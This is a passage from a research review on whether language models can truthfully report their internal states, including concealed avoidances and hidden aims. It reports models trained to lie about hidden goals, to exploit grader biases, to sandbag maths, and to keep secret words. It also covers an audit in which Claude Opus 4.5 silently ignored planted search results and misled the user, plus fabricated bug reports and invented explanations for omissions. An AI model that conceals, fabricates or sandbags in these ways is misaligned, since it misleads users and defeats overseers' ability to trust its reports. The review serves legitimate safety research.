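A model may describe itself accurately without examining what it describes. Lindsey cites the same work as evidence that a model uses one mechanism to judge whether it knows about a person and another to retrieve the facts. The judgment could therefore be right even when the model retrieves no facts or the wrong ones. Similarly, a model might detect that it is leaving something out without being able to identify it.

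Researchers have also tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues asked a model how it would respond to hypothetical prompts, for example whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. The model predicted its own responses better than a second model could, and when the researchers changed its behaviour with further training, its predictions changed too. However, the method failed on more complex tasks.

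Singh and colleagues point out that a model could succeed by simulating its response, without monitoring any internal state. A model could reasonably use simulation to find out what it would say about a kitchen if nobody had banned knives. But the simulation happens after the model has written its description, so it might not show what the model was representing as it wrote.

Similar models may also predict one another well, so comparing a model with a very different one can make its self-knowledge look more special than it is. According to Lindsey's summary of the grammar test from the first section, Song, Hu and Mahowald found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what the similarity between models would produce.

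### Reporting learned preferences

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) found a case in which guessing is much harder. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for fictional characters with random preferences, then asked the models to state those preferences. In a later study, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined what happens inside open models trained in the same way. One of their characters is Gregor Samsa, who is buying a washing machine. His score for each machine is:

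U = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + p₄s₄ + p₅s₅

Each s is an attribute such as noise or price, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each p is the weight Gregor gives it. The training data includes which machine he chooses but never the weights. The researchers then ask for the weights in a new conversation, so the model can't infer them from choices earlier in the conversation. The weights are random, so the model can't guess them from common sense about washing machines either.

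In Plunkett and colleagues' study, the models reported the weights accurately. But Atkinson and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B at two points during its training on 100 characters and found that such reports can lag well behind the model's choices.

| Correlation | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Between the weights behind the model's choices and the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
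| Between the weights the model reported and those behind its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At the earlier point, the model already chose well but could barely report what its choices depended on. The reports then became much more accurate, although the researchers never trained the model to report its preferences. Smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well, but their reports didn't recover similarly. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reports and choices ended up negative.

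The difference may depend on where training stores the preferences. Atkinson and colleagues removed what training had added to successive layers and found that the later version relied on layers about five or six earlier than the first version did. Qwen3-14B reported its preferences poorly after ordinary training, but much better when training could change only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. The researchers suggest that preferences must be available early enough for the model's existing reporting mechanisms to use them.

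The researchers also estimated how much each trained component contributed to choices and to reports. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate reports (1 would mean identical patterns). This suggests that accurate reports draw partly on the same information as the choices. But they built all the accurate models on the later version of Qwen3-32B and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so some of the difference may come from the later version's extra training.

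Singh and colleagues note that a model could report its weights from stored knowledge about itself, without observing a decision as it happens. Such knowledge might be enough for a trained avoidance, because a user mainly needs to know about the habit, such as leaving candles out of every kitchen description. Experimenters could train this habit into a model and ask it at several points during training what it avoids. If avoidances develop as preferences do, the model might reliably avoid candles long before it can say so.

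### Signs of guessing in a list

Suppose a model describing a kitchen lists knives, fire and mess as the concepts it is avoiding. Such common, concrete answers are grounds for suspecting that the model is guessing, especially if it lists the same words for other descriptions. But knives may be both the obvious guess and the right answer, so experimenters need to know how often the model lists knives when it isn't avoiding them.

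They could give the same finished description to a model trained to avoid candles and to an otherwise identical model without that training, and ask each what the writer was avoiding. For each word, they would compare how often the two models list it:

evidence = log₂(rate in the trained model / rate in the untrained model)

If the trained model lists knives 60% of the time and the untrained model 50%, listing knives gives only 0.3 bits of evidence about the training. If the rates for candles are 12% and 1%, listing candles gives 3.6 bits, even though the trained model lists them less often than knives. This comparison would detect a habit the model has learned. For a concept that is active only in one conversation, experimenters would have to change the concept's activations and see whether the list changes.

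Some lists contain little more than associations with the model's input. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma pictures of objects without injecting any thoughts, yet with one wording of the question, it reported an injected thought for 93% of them. It named "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. A model might likewise list "fire" because its description mentions a stove. To test this, experimenters could change the stove to a sink, leave any ban unchanged and check whether "fire" disappears from the list.

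The number of concepts a model lists can also reveal guessing. If it names three avoided concepts whether it is avoiding one, five or none, it is probably following the usual form of such answers. Experimenters should also include descriptions written by someone else but presented to the model as its own. If the model says it deliberately left candles out of one of these descriptions, it is making up an intention, because it never decided what to include.

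The order of the items is a weaker clue. Qwen's right answers tended to come later than its wrong ones, but the injection was still acting on the model while it wrote. Without an injection, later items might only be less obvious guesses. Detailed reasons for each item don't help, since Claude could explain why it had meant to say a word that Lindsey had chosen at random.

A model that lists the wrong concepts may still have noticed that it was avoiding something, so experimenters should score its answer to "Are you leaving something out?" separately from the names it lists. If the model correctly answers "yes" but then guesses "knives" instead of "candles", the user still has a reason to look further.

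## Do models admit to what they are holding back?

A model that guesses "knives" when it is avoiding candles may not have the right answer available. Other models could report the right answer but don't. This is concealment, but it doesn't require any intention to deceive, as Gemma's default "no" to questions about injected thoughts shows.

### Is a false denial a lie?

Suppose experimenters train a model to leave candles out of kitchen descriptions, and it then denies avoiding anything. They can look for "candle" in its activations, ablate the concept to see whether candles reappear in the descriptions, and ask about candles in a different way. No single check is enough, because a concept can be active without affecting anything and a model may work out the correct answer only when asked. If the results of all three checks agree, concealment is the much more likely explanation.

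*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) explains why researchers often can't be sure that a model is lying. A model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and for most of them found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

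They therefore trained 13 models of their own, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. One has learned that the user is female. When it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that it should use the feminine form. When the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, and then answers that it has no information.

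The training examples contained reasoning of this kind, so what looks like a clear case of concealment could be recitation. Cooney and colleagues checked this with new tasks in which the user's gender mattered only indirectly. The models built on the newer of two Qwen versions acted on the gender they had learned in 78% of cases. A model that another team had trained to treat users as female still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

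Cooney and colleagues also point out a circularity. To show that a model believes what it denies, researchers need evidence of the belief, so they can study only lies they can detect in at least one setting. A model that concealed something perfectly would seem unaware of it.

### The same denial from different models

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested whether activations can separate a lie from an honest denial when the text is the same. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, half of them containing a statement that the model had reason to think false. They then took two models that both denied having a certain hidden aim, although one of them did have it, and removed the written reasoning. A probe told the denials apart with an AUC of 99.5%. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest denial,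 so 50% is guessing.)

The two models have different weights, so their activations would differ whatever they were denying. Another test avoids this problem by using a single model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaves normally with customers on a free plan. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers at a threshold that gave 2% false alarms. It flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same aim to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free customers "believes" it has no such aim, in which case its denials to them are honest.

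Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight models with hidden aims whether they had responded truthfully, and compared the score for admitting a falsehood with the score for denying it. This comparison identified lies about as well as the probes did, with a median AUC of 91.3% against 90.8%. A model could deny every lie and still give admission a slightly higher score after a lie than after a truthful response. These results are hard to explain by an inability to tell that it had lied, because the information reaches the scores from which the model picks its answer.

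One exception was a model that had learned to do badly on maths questions in English. The probe barely distinguished its false denials from its honest ones, with an AUC of 63%, but the AUC rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Cooney and colleagues had found that models with this training reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. The model therefore seems to have access to this aim when it is doing maths, but perhaps not when someone merely asks about it. Such a model might be unaware of its habit in one conversation but conceal it in another.

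Cooney and colleagues' own lie detectors did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. Three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had median accuracies of 81% to 85% on the prompted models but only 50% to 65% on the trained ones, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the drop came from the fixed threshold for calling an answer a lie, since the AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, were somewhat better, at 62% to 75%. Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of the same models but trained their probes on far more varied material. A detector may therefore find nothing even when the model still holds the information it is denying.

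### Hidden aims and secret words

The model that hides its aim of exploiting its graders' biases comes from Marks and colleagues (2025). For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because it has learned that the grading software prefers recipes with chocolate. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared it with a model that had no hidden aim. The Jacobian lens listed "reward" and "bias" in the model with the hidden aim, even when the task was a sum, but never in the other model. The logit lens missed both words in the model with the hidden aim, so researchers who relied on it could have wrongly concluded that the model was unaware of its aim rather than hiding it.

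Finding these words doesn't show that they guide each answer, and "reward" is unlikely to help with arithmetic. Another model in the same research learned to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens after the model trained on documents describing such cheating, but before the training stage in which it learned to cheat. To test whether "reward" and "bias" affect the chocolate recipes, the researchers could ablate both words and count how many recipes still contained chocolate.

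Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models that come closer to the kitchen example. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word isn't in the prompt or the training data, so the model has to infer it from hints in its training examples. A second model gives advice that fits a user of one gender, and a third follows coded instructions in the prompt. All three learned not to reveal their secrets when asked directly.

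A smaller model then tried to guess each secret. Given an ordinary reply, it usually guessed better if it also saw readings from inside the model, either words from the logit lens or descriptions of active sparse autoencoder features. Readings from the original models, before they were trained to keep the secrets, barely helped. Readings from the trained models helped less when the reply was a refusal to answer a direct question. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without activating the secret, so the readings would not reveal it.

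Experimenters checking a model's denial that it is avoiding anything should therefore look for "candle" in the activations from the kitchen description as well as those from the denial. The model would have been using the concept while it wrote the description, in order to avoid it. If experimenters check only the denial, they may find no trace of the concept and conclude that the model was honest.

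Changing the form of the conversation revealed the user's gender and the coded instructions more than 90% of the time. It worked much less well for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to training that strongly suppressed the English word itself. That model may have been avoiding the word more than the concept.

In an earlier experiment with secret words, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the logit lens showed a clear peak for "smile" around layers 30 to 37 while the model was hinting at the word. Results like this may make reading a secret from a model's activations look easier than it is. In a first draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word model on little besides its secret, which biased its activations towards the word in general. They later mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation,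 and the readings became less effective.

### What censored models know

Researchers created all of these secrets deliberately. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural case, open models from Chinese developers. These models often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. They sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they must have at least some of the information.

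Casademunt and colleagues had two Qwen3 models judge their own answers to 90 such questions. When the researchers presented the answers as another model's work, the Qwen models identified the false ones nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which has no such censorship. When the researchers instead asked each model directly whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements, the larger model reported more errors that it hadn't made. The smaller one reported errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

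The models could therefore use what they knew to judge a stranger's answer, but did not reliably use it to admit their own errors. This is consistent with concealment, but judging an answer doesn't require introspection. A model can compare the text with what it knows, as GPT-4.1 mini did without access to Qwen's activations. A correct judgment afterwards also doesn't show that the facts were active while the model was writing the falsehood.

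Probes provide some evidence on that point. Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on pairs in which the same statement, such as one about the blue whale, followed an instruction to be accurate in one case and inaccurate in the other. These probes could also detect false answers on the censored topics, although they may have partly picked up on an evasive or official tone. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes reached AUCs of at least 98% on these topics in all but the smallest of six models.

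Other ways of putting the questions made much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, considerably more truthful. None of the methods removed all the false answers.

### The missing search results

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an audit in which an early version of the model ignored search results about the company's interpretability team, though nobody had set out to make it keep a secret. The prompt told the model that users would not see its search results. When a simulated user asked what it was most curious about, the model searched for news of interpretability research and found reports, invented by the auditor, that the team had been closed. It replied, "Okay, so looking at recent developments", and described encouraging progress based on what it already knew, which a user would have taken for a summary of the search.

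The model's activations suggest that it had noticed the reports. The Jacobian lens had listed "fake" and "injection", and a sparse autoencoder showed an active feature for prompt injections, which are texts planted to manipulate a model. Features that researchers had labelled "ignoring prompt injections", "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" were also active around the reply. Anthropic concluded that the model had recognised the reports as planted and represented its silence as a kind of concealment.

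The second conclusion depends on how accurate the feature labels are. The same system card describes a "fraud/deception" feature that was active when someone asked the model to play a human in a harmless role-play, and the "holding back" feature may be similarly broad. Anthropic thinks the omission most likely came from training that teaches the model to ignore suspicious material. It saw the same pattern when the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters. A model can ignore such material without planning to mislead the user, but the user still gets a false account.

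Anthropic had the model continue the transcript in other voices, such as that of someone analysing the conversation. Most of the 30 analyses were favourable to the reply, but 12 acknowledged that it could seem uncooperative or deceptive. One called the assistant's "complete silence" about the missing results "a form of deception". The model could therefore describe the omission when writing in another voice, but anyone who read the full transcript could have done the same. The system card doesn't report any answer from the assistant itself to a direct question about the missing results.

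Later in the lens study's conversation, the user asks whether the model saw the results. At the question mark, before the model replied, the lens listed "transparency", "honest", "truth" and "disclosure". These readings suggest that the question had made candour relevant, but only the reply could show whether the model admitted what it had left out.

A later audit shows how the prompt can make such words appear in the lens. Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and didn't tell the user. "Secret" appeared in the lens just after the wrong output arrived, but "hiding" had appeared before then, when there was nothing to conceal. The researchers trace "hiding" to a prompt that described tool use as private.

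### An objection that the model never made

When researchers committed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to an option it had rejected, the lens showed "BUT", which is even harder to classify. In the 12% of cases where the model didn't go on to argue for that option, it nearly always stopped writing. It backtracked only once, to say that it had no preferences.

Sonnet 4.5 does object to some answers that others write for it. When the researchers committed it to a factual error, or to a choice that contradicted the stated views of a person in the question, it nearly always corrected the answer or stopped, and it argued for the wrong answer in only 3% of cases. "BUT" was not prominent in these cases, although other conflict words, such as "false" and "despite", were.

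The model may have had an objection that it didn't voice, or it may have had only a mild preference and seen nothing wrong with defending the other side, as people do in debates. The researchers could ask it afterwards which option it would have chosen itself. If it names its original preference, it may have been silent only because nobody asked, or it may be weighing the options again from scratch. If ablating "BUT" changed the answer, the answer would depend on the earlier reaction.

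### Hints in written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, often where users can't see it. This reasoning is also a kind of report, since readers use it to learn how the model reached its answer. Researchers test it by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a professor favours a particular option. If the hint leads the model to pick that option, an honest account should say so. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed a hint it had used only about a quarter of the time.

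In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 newer open models. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
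| Neither | 11.8% |

These models seem far more open in their reasoning than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was, but the studies used different methods. Young's search words include common ones such as "pattern" and "evaluation", and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. The model may also have given some of the wrong answers even without a hint. In a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), one method of scoring the reasoning counted 69.7% of cases as honest about the hint and another counted 82.6%.

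The gap between how often models mention a hint in their reasoning and in their answers is too large to be an artifact of the word search, and it varies widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention a hint in any of its 819 answers, although it did in its reasoning in 93% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not its answer in only 19.6% of cases.

Models were most open about the professor, whom they mentioned in both their reasoning and their answer 59% of the time. They mentioned the hint only in their reasoning in 63% of cases when it came from leaked or stolen information, and in 72% when it was based on an earlier answer. A simple explanation is that the user asked for an answer and didn't ask where it came from. Discretion about an embarrassing source could explain the 63% but not the 72%, because there is nothing embarrassing about an earlier answer.

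### Asking why Einstein is missing

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models why they had left an item out of a list. They used 50 requests for lists, each with one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Before the model answered, the researchers inserted an instruction into its reasoning to avoid that item. Some instructions included an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans, and others a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name.

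| Model | Left the item out: extreme reason | Left the item out: plausible reason | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 56% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92% | 93% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 86% | 1% | 14% |

When the models didn't disclose the real reason, they made one up, such as that Einstein would overshadow the others or that they had wanted a range of fields. These explanations were plausible, like those of the students who credited their mothers' detergent.

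The disclosure rates probably understate DeepSeek-R1's candor. Hao and colleagues report a follow-up for every altered response, including those where the model kept Einstein in the list and so had nothing to disclose. If all its disclosures of plausible reasons came from the 56% of lists that left the item out, the rate for those lists would be about 63%. With the same correction, the rate for extreme reasons would be only 7%.

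Qwen3-235B disclosed a plausible reason about four times as often as an extreme one, although both were in the same place. An inability to see the inserted text doesn't explain this difference very well. One reply described an unprofessional instruction in the model's "private" reasoning, so that model could evidently read the text. Qwen3-235B may have been concealing a reason that reflected badly on it. But the researchers had written that reason, and the model may have declined to accept hatred of humans as its own motive. Hao and colleagues counted a reply as disclosure only if the model accepted the reason as part of its own decision.

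They also found that directions associated with deception and sycophancy were strongly active while the models gave invented explanations. This suggests the explanations may be deceptive, but a hateful sentence earlier in the conversation might activate these directions whatever the model says next. A stronger test would be to subtract the deception direction during the follow-up and check whether the model discloses the reason more often.

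The follow-up question also named the missing item and asked only why it was missing, and people answer that kind of question badly too. Hao and colleagues didn't ask the models which scientist they had decided to leave out. A model could have answered that question with "Einstein" without defending the reason.

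## Can training make these reports more accurate?

In some of the failures described so far, the model seems to have the information it needs to answer correctly. Gemma answers "no" by default even when an injection has disturbed its activations, and Qwen's later layers can strongly favour "yes" until just before the output. If so, a little training might make these reports more accurate.

Training can also teach a model to give answers that merely sound right. Whether training makes reports more truthful depends on what the researchers reward and on whether the improvement extends to states that did not occur during training.

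### Noticing an injected concept

Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, which they added to the output of one layer's MLP in Gemma 3 27B, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They trained it on 400 concepts, with ten injection trials and ten control trials for each. The target answer was "yes" plus the name of the concept in injection trials and "no" in control trials.

On 100 new concepts, the best such vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points. The share of trials in which Gemma reported a thought and named it correctly rose by 54.7 points, and there were still no false positives. When the researchers wrote the "yes" for Gemma, the vector improved naming by only 21.9 points, so a large part of the gain came from concepts that Gemma could already name once it had said "yes". The vector is the same in every trial, so it can't carry information about a particular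 injection. Macar and colleagues conclude that it mainly makes Gemma more assertive about what it already detects.

In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained the same model with a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that researchers can switch on and off. They injected concepts only into the prompt, so the injection wasn't steering the model as it wrote its answer. Some of their prompts also replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary words, such as "east" for an injection and "west" for none, so a general push towards "yes" would be less useful.

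On 50 new nouns, the trained model detected every injection and made no false claims. A second adapter, also trained to name the concepts, gave the right word for 84.6% of injections. But these skills hardly transferred to other tasks. The model trained only to detect injections named 2.6% of the injected concepts, up from 0% before training. Neither adapter significantly improved the model's ability to follow "think about" and "don't think about" instructions while copying a sentence.

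Thompson and colleagues also asked about properties of the injected concept. The model that could name concepts said that concrete, symbols and spears were living, and gave "champions" as the opposite of "champions". The researchers conclude that detecting and naming injections may have little to do with representing one's own mental states.

Some of this evidence is weak, because the tests covered only six concepts per question and the untrained model also did badly. When asked whether the concept was living or nonliving, the trained model once answered "Popes", so it may simply have learned to name something whatever the question. The lack of better control is also weak evidence about reports, since a person who can't stop thinking about a white bear may still report the thought accurately. The failure to transfer from detection to naming matters more here. A model with the same training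 might reliably notice that it is leaving something out and still wrongly guess that it is "knives".

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested which disturbances a trained model can detect. Their best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts and named the concept in 71.2%, whereas the untrained version detected 7.9%. They then trained Gemma 2 9B and tested it on concept vectors computed in other ways and scaled to the same length. It detected about nine in ten of the vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, but fewer than one in ten of those that pointed in a very different direction.

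The model had therefore learned to recognise a family of directions, partly because the researchers' training examples included random vectors for which the right answer was "no". This could seriously limit reports about avoided concepts. If a model represents "avoid bread" along a different direction from "bread", a detector trained on "bread" would miss it.

The training also lowered Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0% and raised the share of harmful requests Qwen complied with from 1% to 23%.

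### Explaining its own decisions

A model can detect a concept without being able to explain how it affected the answer. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a checkable version of the "why" question. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: B", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed, and to what. A copy of the model learned to predict these outcomes.

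In another task, the model completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replaced some of its activations with those for a sentence about Rome. The copy again had to predict what would happen.

| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Fully correct: removing a hint | Fully correct: replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
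| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that only 8.6% of the hints would change its answer, although about half of them did. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly denied that an item's position had influenced their choice. With training, Qwen did considerably better than Llama, which suggests some privileged access. Qwen may have done this by working out how it would answer without the hint, but a user could still rely on the result to tell whether the hint mattered.

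The advantage apparently comes from having similar activations, though, rather than strictly from being the same model. The researchers trained a copy of Qwen to explain the unchanged original, so the copy was explaining a model slightly different from itself. They also had models describe what various directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations represent. The older Llama-3-8B did this as well as Llama-3.1-8B, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse.

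Li warns in *Introspective Interpretability* that such training can reward obvious guesses. For example, it is obvious that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of". Similarly, a model trained on kitchen descriptions that mostly avoid knives could learn to say "knives" every time. To prevent this, the training set would need many omissions that are hard to guess, such as candles.

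### Learning to confess

Other training aims to make models more willing to report what they can already report. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used only 770 training examples. In each, GPT-4.1 answered a school-level question and then honestly reported whether its answer was true. Half of the answers were wrong.

The tests used long tasks in which the prompt gave the model a secret aim and an instruction to keep it confidential. One aim was to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. The original model never admitted to its secret aim, but the trained model nearly always did. The trained model falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where it had no such aim. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

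Training on quiz answers transferred impressively to reports of aims, but the model didn't need to observe its own activations, because the aims were in the prompt. It reported the aims it had been given whether or not it had achieved them. This training should therefore help when a model is told to suppress a concept and must choose between obeying the ban and answering truthfully. It is less likely to help a model report a habit that no prompt mentions, such as omitting candles.

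OpenAI has trained models to write a separate "confession" after their main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), it rewarded honesty in the confession independently of how well the model had done the task, and the models rarely failed to confess misbehaviour. That is weak evidence of accuracy unless they also rarely confessed to things they hadn't done. The paper's own method trains an honest persona in an adapter that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so that the training can't change the answer.

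*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test for learned habits. The researchers made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained one adapter that made every copy describe its own habit.

The adapter also worked on models with quite different habits, even though they had been trained not to report them. It produced a correct description at least once for 50 of 56 such models. An AI investigator identified the habit in 59% of its attempts when it could use the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool, although the investigator had ten guesses in each attempt. With the adapter, a model that secretly exploits its graders' biases reported 16 of 52 such behaviours instead of 2, but it never mentioned that its aim was to score well with the graders.

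The adapter's main weakness is that it often makes a model falsely claim habits from the adapter's own training set. With the adapter, two models that deliberately underperform reported doing so in 33% of responses, but comparable models that don't deliberately underperform also reported it in 15.8% of responses. On the scale used earlier for lists of avoided concepts, one such report gives only about one bit of evidence.

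As with Gemma, a very small change had a large effect. Adding a single trained vector to Qwen3-14B more than doubled its rate of correct descriptions. Shenoy and colleagues think this suggests that the information was already accessible, but they don't claim that the reports meet the privileged-access standard.

### Changing the state along with the report

Training a model to describe its state can also change that state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method designed to use this effect, called *counterfactual reflection training*.

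The Anthropic researchers interrupted partial transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 at work, each with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model answered with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained the model to produce the same answer without the principles. They never trained it to act differently in the transcripts, and they didn't ask it to reflect during testing.

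In one test, the model had to continue from a transcript in which it had failed to find a software bug and faked one by editing the code, and then summarise its progress. A grader scored each summary from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. A second test used role-plays in which the prompt told the model to deceive the user.

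After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the Jacobian lens before the model began its reply. The researchers ablated the vectors for these and related words in both versions of the model.

| Average dishonesty score | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Fabricated bug, with ablation | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role-play | 0.38 | 0.05 |
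| Deceptive role-play, with ablation | 0.48 | 0.23 |

For the fabricated bug, ablation removed nearly all the improvement and had no effect on the original model. The role-play result is less clear, because ablation made the original model more deceptive too. The gap between the two versions shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement in role-play didn't depend on those words.

The method affects the state because a model attends to the preceding transcript when it writes a reflection. Training can therefore make the reflection more likely by changing how the model processes the transcript, and those changes remain when nobody asks for a reflection.

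Training a model to say what it is avoiding could also change the activations it is supposed to report on. For example, training it to answer "knives" after a kitchen description might make "knives" more active while it writes the description. The report would then agree better with a probe, but partly because training had changed the activations to match the report. Researchers could separate this effect from more accurate reporting by running the same text through the original model and scoring the reports against both models' activations.

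### Asking another model to describe the activations

Researchers can also train a second model to describe the first model's activations in words, leaving the first unchanged. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about activation vectors in ordinary language. These models could handle tasks unlike those in their training, and they matched or beat existing tools in tests of finding hidden behaviour.

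*Natural language autoencoders*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, need no labelled answers. One model, V, turns an activation h into a description d, and another model, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description:

d = V(h), ĥ = R(d)

Training rewards descriptions that bring ĥ close to h. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that this closeness can be used to assess how much of the original state a description retains.

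Nobody asks the original model anything, so a ban or a default "no" can't distort its answer, and no question disturbs its state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the method on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, even though the describing model had been built for the versions that hadn't yet been trained to do this.

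But a describer could also recover the surrounding text from the activation and guess the avoided concept from hints in that text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* calls this "text inversion", the usual objection to such methods. Descriptions, like self-reports, therefore need to be compared with the guesses of a reader who sees only the text.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, generated descriptions of how a word-hiding model's activations differed from those of its original version, and recovered the secret word for most of the models. If both versions read the same text, subtracting one set of activations from the other should remove much of what the text contributes. However, when they combined concepts by adding and subtracting vectors, as in an analogy, the descriptions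 usually named the result but rarely the word they had subtracted. The descriptions might similarly omit an avoided concept that later layers had suppressed.

Describers can confabulate as well. Their training begins with summaries of the text before each activation, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), so they start out practised at writing plausible accounts of a passage. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that further training made the descriptions better at predicting what a model would do, but also added more details that the context didn't support. Training doesn't penalize a false detail if R can still rebuild the activation. Chen's alternative rewards a description for how well it captures the whole range of activations that would fit it, which kept the gains in prediction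 and slowed the growth of invented details.

### Is a trained report still independent evidence?

Suppose a knife probe is right 80% of the time, and the concept is active in half of all descriptions. If the probe reads positive, the concept is 80% likely to be active. If the model's own report is also right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the probe's, a matching "yes" raises the probability to 94%. If the model has learned to reproduce the probe's output, its "yes" leaves the probability at 80%.

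Most trained reports would fall in between. In the experiment with directions in Llama's activations, the trained model's descriptions predicted those activations slightly better than the labels it had learned from. Training on many examples can average out random mistakes in the labels, but not consistent ones, such as a probe's response to the word "knives" in a ban.

Labels from interventions avoid this problem. Macar and colleagues knew without a probe whether they had injected a concept, and Li, Guo and colleagues could see whether removing a hint changed the answer. For avoidance, experimenters could ablate candidate concepts one at a time, see which ones appear in the description once ablated, and train the model to name those. They should then test its reports with a method they didn't use in training.

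Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn that training on the signals from interpretability tools makes those signals less useful. If training changes the weights that produce the avoidance, it can make the model's reports match the probe's readings by altering the activations that the probe reads. An adapter active only when the model answers the question would leave both the original avoidance and the probe's reading of it unchanged.
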